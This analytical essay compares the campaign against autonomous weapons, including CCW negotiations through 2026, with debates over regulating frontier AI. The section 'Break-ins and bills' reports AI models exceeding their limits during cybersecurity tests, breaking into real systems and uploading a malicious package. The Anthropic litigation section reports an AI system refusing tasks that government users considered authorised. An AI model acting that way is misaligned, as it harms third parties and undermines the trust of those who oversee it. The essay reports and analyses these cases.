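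## Autonomous weapons: an attempt to win the argument before deployment

In 2007 two academics separately warned about weapons that would choose their own targets. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wanted governments to agree on a code of conduct for such weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in his article "Killer Robots" who would be to blame if such a weapon committed a war crime.

Sparrow imagined an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and if it really makes its own choices, they could not have foreseen this attack. The commander ordered the mission but did not order the killing of these soldiers. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that fighting a war justly requires that someone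 can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

His argument is strongest when applied to a kind of machine that nobody had built in 2007. A commander who deploys a predictable weapon is as responsible for the result as one who orders an artillery barrage. Holding the commander responsible becomes more difficult as the weapon's choices become harder to foresee.

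Sharkey, Sparrow and two colleagues founded their committee in 2009, but governments paid little attention to autonomous weapons until Human Rights Watch published its report on 19 November 2012. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons two days later. Its officials must have started work on the directive much earlier, so some people in government were thinking about the problem before the campaign existed.

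The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, and diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. Governments agree almost unanimously that campaigners put the subject on the UN's arms control agenda, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020). Critics of armed drones had needed about eight years after the first strike to start a sustained debate, whereas this time critics had a diplomatic forum before most armies had anything resembling the weapon they feared.

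### Leaving drones out

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report distinguished autonomous weapons from armed drones by whether a person chose each target. A person chose the targets of a remotely piloted Predator, so it did not count as autonomous, though governments' use of it could be wrong for other reasons.

This made the campaign easier to join. Drone critics disagreed about whether the problem was the aircraft or the policy of killing suspects abroad, and a campaign about autonomy didn't need to settle that. A government could also support the campaign without giving up any weapons it already had. In 2018 President Macron of France told Wired that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons, a few months after his government decided to arm its Reaper drones. He saw no conflict between the two, and the campaign's definition of autonomous weapons didn't cover remotely piloted drones like the Reaper.

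The separation also had drawbacks. Campaigners had no victims to show, while people in Pakistan and Yemen who had lost relatives to drones had no place in the new campaign. The test let drone users defend themselves by saying that a person always made the decision. It also left out software that recommends targets for a person to approve, even if the person has only seconds to look.

The boundary campaigners had drawn was not very stable either, because it separated two ways of operating what might be the same aircraft. A software update can make a drone autonomous, and someone watching it from the ground would probably notice no difference.

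### Dignity, responsibility and control

Of the three arguments for treating autonomous weapons as a separate class, the argument from dignity is the most radical because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argues that letting machines make life-and-death decisions dehumanises violence. When a machine kills a soldier, it has matched sensor readings to a pattern. Nobody has considered whether this particular person should die, so the person is treated as an object to be processed.

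A sceptic will answer that war has never offered much dignity. A gunner who shells a grid reference doesn't consider the people there, and it's hard to see why a soldier should prefer being killed by someone who hates him to being killed by a machine. Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that the gunner could have considered them, which a machine can't do, and may be blamed for not doing so. The soldier dies in both cases, and the difference, though real, shows only that the gunner did wrong in a way the machine can't.

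Sparrow made the argument from responsibility, and governments have accepted part of it. In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which was that people must stay responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Russia and the United States joined that consensus, which was easy for them because the principle does not specify how much a commander must know about what a weapon will do before he can fairly be blamed for it.

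The argument about control connects the other two. If someone understands the weapon, knows roughly what it will encounter and can stop it, that person has made a decision about the people it kills and can answer for it. The advocacy group Article 36 called this "meaningful human control". Rosert and Sauer summarise a legal version of the argument, that only people can make the judgements the law of war demands, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. On that view, handing the decision to a machine is unlawful in itself, however accurate the machine is.

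### A matter of degree

Opponents of new rules usually answer that autonomy comes in degrees and that militaries have used weapons with a good deal of it for decades, such as the Phalanx ship's gun, which can fire without an order for each shot. Existing law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a weapons review can reject a machine that can't do this. According to Jurist, Russia argued in 2026 that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

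At a CCW meeting in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines do not "panic". According to Human Rights Watch, Cuba's delegation replied that a human tendency to panic might be a good thing. Panama complained that the meeting was not meant to promote arms.

Cuba's point was better than it may sound. A frightened soldier may shoot a child, but a soldier may also refuse an order to do so, while a machine has neither fear nor reluctance. Still, if machines killed fewer civilians in the same fights, it would be hard to tell victims' families that a human error would have respected their relatives' dignity more. Neither side had much evidence about error rates in real combat. Good results on a test range are weak evidence of how a weapon would perform against an enemy trying to fool its sensors.

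Militaries have reasons to want autonomous weapons even if the weapons don't save civilians. Rosert and Sauer list lower staffing costs, freedom from radio links that an enemy can jam, and above all speed, because the weapon doesn't have to wait for an operator. A rule that restored human control would take away some of that speed.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Opponents of a treaty often say that autonomous weapons don't exist yet and also that automation is nothing new. Both statements can be true if "autonomous" means something different in each, which is why the argument over definitions has lasted so long.

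Under a demanding definition, autonomous weapons do not exist yet. Britain's definition required a machine to understand higher-level intent. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. No sensible army would buy a weapon it could not stop, so a country could support a ban on weapons that fit China's definition and carry on with nearly everything it was developing.

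Under the functional definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human action. Rosert and Sauer trace this definition to official American doctrine and say that the ICRC and the campaign later adopted it. Weapons that meet it already exist, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, but it may also cover a ship's gun that few people want to ban.

Some cases in between are hard to classify. Suppose an operator picks out a truck on a video screen, the enemy jams the signal, and the drone's software steers it the rest of the way. Most people would call this guidance, because a person chose the target. But if the truck drives behind a building and the software picks up a different truck on the other side, nobody chose that second truck. The same drone, with the same software, has then done what the campaign wants to forbid, and the operator may never find out.

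Partly for this reason, many governments stopped trying to define a forbidden weapon and began discussing what people must be able to do. By 2022 most CCW states favoured a "two-track approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit those that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people. A test based on human control is more workable than one based on whether a machine is truly autonomous, but negotiators would still have to decide how much control is meaningful. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, nominally had control because they could have stopped their missiles.

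### Methods from landmines and lasers

The campaign recruited veterans of earlier campaigns and used many of the same methods. By May 2020 it was a coalition of 160 organisations in 66 countries. It held briefings for diplomats, and sympathetic engineers signed open letters. The Future of Life Institute, an American group outside the coalition, led the production of "Slaughterbots", a widely watched film about swarms of tiny killer drones.

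Rosert and Sauer thought the campaigners against autonomous weapons were copying their past successes too closely. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how campaigners described the weapon, whom they mobilised and where they sought a rule. The campaign mobilised supporters well but had trouble describing the weapon, and in 2020 it lacked a government willing to lead.

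| Feature | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", vivid but futuristic |
| Characteristic injury | Lost sight | Lost limbs | None |
| Recognisable object | Fairly | Fairly | No, it may look like a remotely operated weapon |
| Existing legal principle | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction between soldiers and civilians | None that it necessarily breaks |
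| Evidence of harm | Medical studies of the eye | Hospital data and photographs | No victims' images or casualty data |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW | Outside the CCW, after it failed | CCW |

The legal principle caused the most trouble. Campaigners had argued that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians, the argument that had worked against landmines. The comparison is partly sound, because no person chooses the victim of either weapon. But software, unlike a mine, might eventually be able to recognise a child. If it improved that much, a campaign that relied on the machines' inability to identify civilians could lose its case.

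Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended relying more on arguments about human dignity, and asking governments to accept a duty to keep control over weapons rather than a ban on one type of weapon. They also advised staying in the CCW and challenging its habit of deciding by consensus, which the convention does not strictly require. In 2020 only 30 CCW states supported a ban, which they considered too few for a treaty outside the CCW to succeed.

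Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis of the definition problem holds up well, and campaigners had already begun to ask for a duty of control. Their advice on the CCW looks less practical, because governments that benefit from consensus would resist a proposal to abandon it. Comparing two successful campaigns with an unfinished one also can't establish which of their differences mattered, and Rosert and Sauer say that their method does not rank the ingredients. Ranking them would require adding campaigns that failed despite having clear injuries to point to and governments leading them.

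### What the public thinks, and when

Human Rights Watch had appealed to the Martens clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience". If most people find killer robots abhorrent, campaigners can therefore argue that the weapons already violate the law.

Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, reported a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed the weapons and 26 per cent favoured them. Military personnel, veterans and their families opposed them more strongly than the general public, and serving troops opposed them most. This is evidence against the view that only civilians frightened by films object to such weapons.

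Michael Horowitz, then still an academic, doubted that people would remain opposed to autonomous weapons when faced with a realistic choice. Horowitz (2016), *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested which details changed Americans' views through two survey experiments, in which different groups read different scenarios. People became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when the weapons would protect American troops.

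Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz replied on the same blog in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). They disagree partly about what a conscience is. Many people will accept torture in a poll if the scenario includes a ticking bomb, but few lawyers would conclude from this that the public conscience permits torture. Still, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty does face rivals and have troops to protect. Horowitz's questions are probably the better guide to whether voters would punish it for refusing to sign, and Carpenter's to whether people feel that something is wrong.

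Critics also suspected that the phrase "killer robots" was causing the fear, but the label affected media coverage more than opinion. Carpenter asked different people differently worded questions and reported on Duck of Minerva that support was the same whether the question named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

In 2018 Kevin Young and Carpenter studied the influence of science fiction in an experiment they summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked some respondents, but not others, about popular culture before asking for their views on the weapons. These questions raised opposition mainly among keen consumers of science fiction. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were also more opposed, but this is only a correlation, because people who dislike armed machines may also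 enjoy being scared by them.

Campaigners had been advised to emphasize dignity, but in later experiments with Americans, opposition to autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether people believed the weapons make more mistakes than human operators. The evidence that concern for dignity drives opposition was weaker. The dignity argument would still apply if the technology improved, but it seems to persuade the public less, though polls can't settle whether it is the better argument.

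### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

For nearly a decade, progress in the CCW talks consisted mostly of changes in wording. In December 2021 the parties told their expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that Human Rights Watch called weak. In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what sort of instrument. Outside the CCW, 152 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons in December 2023, and four voted against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules by 2026.

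The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Even so, 98 was a clear majority in a convention with 128 parties.

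Consensus meant that a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text from draft to draft. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark words that somebody disputes. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the language of 2023. After that, the drafts went like this:

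- On Friday afternoon delegates saw a plan to negotiate a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was.
- Overnight it became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
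- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final text commits the parties to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding.

The choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" mattered because a government that agrees to negotiate has more or less accepted that there should be a deal, with only its terms left open. A government can help to elaborate something for two years and still say that it never wanted it. Delegates told Løvold that Russia's head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind.

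Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat whose country wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

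That diplomat seems about right. Since 2021, the parties have moved from "possible measures" to a single instrument with a set date. But this is less than most of them asked for, because they have no promise that the instrument will bind anyone, and each of them can still block it.

### On the battlefield by then

By the time of the conference, it was unclear whether the debate still preceded deployment. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used loitering munitions programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the investigators did not show that any of these weapons had chosen and killed a person by itself. In Ukraine, drone operators now commonly respond to jamming by using drones that fly the last stretch without a pilot once an operator has picked the target.

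Reports from Geneva differed on how far autonomous weapons were already in use. Reuters reported alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) said autonomous weapons "may become common".

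These accounts are compatible if they describe different weapons, or if armies own drones that can attack independently but seldom let them do so. Outsiders usually can't tell which mode a drone was in when it struck. Landmines leave fragments and laser weapons leave burns on the retina, but a drone strike causes the same wounds whether a person or software chose the target. Investigators would need the drone's software logs, which the army that used it has good reason to withhold.

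The missing injury is therefore a problem for enforcement as well as publicity. Even with a treaty in force, it would be hard to prove that a particular attack had broken it. Requiring armies to keep records of each attack might help, but only if they let outsiders read them.

### Early debate and restraint

The campaign succeeded if its aim was to have the argument before the weapon was common. Thirteen years after the coalition formed, about 100 governments want binding rules or are open to negotiating them. Military powers that object to a treaty still feel obliged to say that people remain responsible. When the first disputed uses came, there was already a forum for discussing them and a vocabulary for describing what was wrong, neither of which existed for drones in 2002.

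There is much less evidence that the campaign has restrained anyone. No public record shows a major military power cancelling a weapon because of it. Some may have kept an operator in the loop partly to avoid criticism, but they also have their own reasons to do so, since they don't want drones attacking their own side. The Pentagon's senior reviews are a real procedural check, but officials had evidently designed them before the campaign began.

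The campaign may also have had effects that are hard to see. Without the scrutiny, some governments might have bought cruder machines sooner. A fair test would check whether armies were slower to field weapons that fell inside the campaign's definition than similar ones just outside it. The definition has been too unsettled, and the programmes too secret, for anyone to do this well.

Starting early did not give the critics the advantage that Collingridge's dilemma might suggest. In principle the weapons were easiest to give up when few armies had them, but the governments best placed to build them could say at first that nobody knew what they would be like, and later that existing law was enough. Rosert and Sauer found Russia doubting in 2020 that the subject was ready for discussion. By 2026 its delegation was relying on existing law, and its army was fighting a war in which both sides used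 AI-guided drones.

Treating autonomous weapons as a separate class drew attention once Human Rights Watch had taken up the subject. It helped less with writing a rule, because campaigners had singled out a way of using many different weapons. They also couldn't point to a closely similar weapon that was already condemned. The nearest was the landmine, and that comparison gets weaker as sensors improve.

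Campaigners now have to decide whether to leave the CCW. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2022, pointing to treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons that states had negotiated outside it, with deadlines and votes. Rosert and Sauer's objection that too few governments would follow is much weaker now than it was in 2020, and the seven countries behind the November proposal could provide the leadership they found missing. Such a treaty could probably be ready fairly soon, since the landmine talks took only 14 months.

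Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The landmine treaty influenced some countries that never joined it, but its campaigners had photographs of injured people to show, and five members bordering Russia have since left. In the CCW, the same three governments would take part in the negotiations, and any one of them can block the text in 2028.

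## Frontier AI: developers who say their product is new

People were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI well before anyone could buy it. By 2012, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about how a superintelligent machine might act against human interests. AI developers have also warned about their own technology in terms that the Predator's makers never used. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war.

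The warnings have continued. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) describes workers at one AI company posting that September about possible human extinction, while opinion pages in major American newspapers called for action. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, thinks scenarios of machines escaping and designing viruses are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't lead to realistic policies.

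Calling a product unprecedented also helps sell it, as Rayner's novelty trap would predict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists compare their risks to those of the nuclear age while replacing that era's safety thresholds with their own. This could be true even of companies whose staff sincerely fear the technology, since sincerity doesn't make a company a good judge of how much risk other people should bear.

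### What "normal" means

The best-known argument against treating AI as a separate class is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because new methods must first be turned into products and organisations must then change how they work.

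A technology can be normal on this definition and still transform society, as electricity and the internet did. It can also surprise people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of chatbots whose flattery has harmed some users, which most observers did not foresee. They don't claim that AI will stop improving, and they don't oppose all new law. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists transparency and auditing requirements among the measures that both camps support. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

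They do reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, along with policies that depend on it, such as requiring a licence for each model. They argue mainly that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it, so there are many points at which to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some new rules, so their framing is not quite incremental, but they do argue from precedent. They reason from what happened to a familiar group of technologies, so their argument depends heavily on whether AI belongs in that group. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is logically sound, since something without precedent could still spread slowly. Its author nevertheless thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because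 an abnormal technology makes it more important not to slow down defences while adversaries speed up. Someone can therefore consider AI unprecedented and still conclude that it needs fewer restrictions.

In November 2026 Rishi Bommasani joined the two in announcing a research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. They argue that many AI chief executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they too expect it to override everything else. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI adapted to fit them. The three place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

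In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that keeping control of AI needed no drastic intervention. The 2026 piece begins by saying that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and none of their four main theses uses the word "normal". The two statements are compatible, because the first is about controlling AI and the second is about how society adapts to it, but the later piece is hard to read as reassurance. The organisation also plans to measure whether AI can automate AI research. In its first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by frontier AI agents, although AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check.

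### When a new model counts as new

Developers who call AI unprecedented still release it in steps, and someone has to decide which steps need a new review. The European Union has detailed rules for this. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model and report serious incidents.

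Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its own developer updates after the main training run is still the same model. The developer's duties last for the model's whole life, so they also cover updates. If a different company modifies the model, it normally takes on a provider's duties for the modification only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Very few modifications come near this threshold. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model, because a small amount of further training can be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

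Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has been through the full assessment. The new model must do no better than the reference model on relevant quick tests of capability. It must also have no foreseeable new way of causing serious harm, and no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

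This is a sensible way to use a precedent, because the developer has to demonstrate the resemblance for each risk and can't simply assert it. The word "known" is a weakness, though, because a developer that has looked less carefully will know of fewer differences.

Companies' own safety frameworks at first tied evaluations to multiples of "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised evaluations at every doubling. Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase or every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements.

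As with weapons that engineers keep upgrading, the choice of baseline matters more than the size of the threshold. Suppose a company's rule requires an assessment when effective compute increases fourfold, and the company releases six models in a row, each with twice the effective compute of the one before. If it compares each model with the previous release, no model needs an assessment, although the sixth has 64 times the effective compute of the model they started from. Every second release needs one if the baseline is the last model the company fully assessed, as it was under Anthropic's rule.

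All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, which they can do without anyone's permission. OpenAI's 2025 version relies more on judging whether a release could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability. That is closer to what people want to know than whether compute has doubled, but it also makes it easier for a company in a hurry to decide that a release won't reach that level.

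### A person approves each strike

Armed forces also use AI to recommend targets. The software combines phone records, video and other intelligence to flag and rank people or places, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. Since a person selects the target, the software isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Lawyers might not review it as a weapon either, because it doesn't injure anyone by itself. Militaries call it decision support and compare it to the human staff who have always prepared target lists for commanders.

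In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly checking that it belonged to a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

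If the officers' account is accurate, one person could get through 180 names in an hour. The Patriot crews of 2003 had to decide fast because they thought a missile was approaching, but nothing about a list of names requires such speed. In earlier wars, human staff worked slowly enough to limit how many killings a commander could be asked to approve. Decision support removes that limit without changing anyone's formal authority.

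Language models make the boundary even less clear. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon's plan to put commercial models on its networks changes who really makes decisions. A model that summarises a thousand intelligence reports doesn't recommend a target, but it affects what the officer knows when choosing one.

### "Any lawful use"

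In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. In it, the Department of War (2026) predicted that AI would redefine military affairs. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy also required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a new board could waive any non-statutory requirement that slowed the delivery of AI. Read literally, that might include Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The strategy thus presented AI as a revolution in warfare that existing law was sufficient to limit.

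American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

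Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date, telling the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, he wrote, but AI can assemble them into a picture of somebody's whole life.

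Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He objected that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons yet, and that proper oversight didn't exist. A better model would weaken this objection but strengthen the one about surveillance.

The department held that the law is the limit, and that the government decides what to do within it. Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose". In a memo of 2 March, his under secretary, Emil Michael, complained of terms "that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Michael later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

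This argument has force because voters can't remove a technology company's chief executive as they can a president, and commanders can't easily plan around a supplier who might object halfway through an operation. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But "lawful" is a looser limit on autonomous weapons than it sounds, because much of the American restraint on them comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite.

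On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

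The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary. The judge noted that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or alter a model once it was in place.

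On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges pointed out that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The California order describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security work.

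On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

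Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that says existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, but neither ruled on whether the law is adequate. The appeals court's majority left the balancing of "competing risks" to the president and the secretary. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that this exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If so, other suppliers will have a reason to accept "any lawful use" without asking what the law fails to cover.

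### Break-ins and bills

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, while the litigation continued, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

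The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in one of its own tests and replayed the scenario to find the cause. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. This is evidence against the explanation that models behave this way because they believe they are in an exercise.

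Someone who considers AI a normal technology can still describe the 2026 incidents as ordinary accidents, since people misconfigured a test and better isolation would have prevented the harm. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a precedent: programs able to find software flaws on a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and became mainly a tool for defenders. People decide what to do about the flaws those programs find, but in those incidents nobody had decided to attack the systems that the models entered.

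The break-ins also bear on a central part of the thesis. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Other organisations' security is one such limit, and the models got past some of it. This is a small counterexample, because a few intrusions are far from overcoming the institutions of a whole society. But sceptics can no longer call a model breaking out of its test environment science fiction, as they could until 2026. Campaigners once said the same of autonomous weapons.

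By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

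If any of these bills passes, American law will treat frontier AI as a separate category. Whether the break-ins prompted the bills is less clear. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that closely fits the break-ins. But the bills also followed months of public alarm about extinction and self-improving AI, and what their sponsors said while drafting them would be better evidence. Meanwhile, the executive branch had spent much of the year trying to get a developer to accept fewer restrictions.

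Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government. They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each feature. Schiff's approval requirement clearly has the first feature but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. For the second feature, Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind a company whose tool a criminal misuses. That describes much of the risk from AI, but not the break-ins, where there was no criminal and the developers were running or commissioning the tests. By the same standard, the Pentagon's action against Anthropic looks more extraordinary than the bills do, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite it as a worrying example of government control.

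### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Frontier AI, like chemistry, has many uses besides fighting. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* matches several general-purpose technologies with the agreements they led to, including chemical compounds with the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear fission with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In these cases, governments found a military use that they could separate from the rest. A factory making nerve agent needs different ingredients and equipment from one making fertiliser, so inspectors can learn to tell them apart. With frontier AI, however, the same model may help plan an air raid and help a student with an essay.

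Experts disagree about how much arms control can do for AI. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) conclude that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, thought agreements might be possible in some cases, since states can restrict how armed forces use a technology without banning it. Either way, governments would have trouble seeing what AI their rivals had. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this problem among the limits of comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

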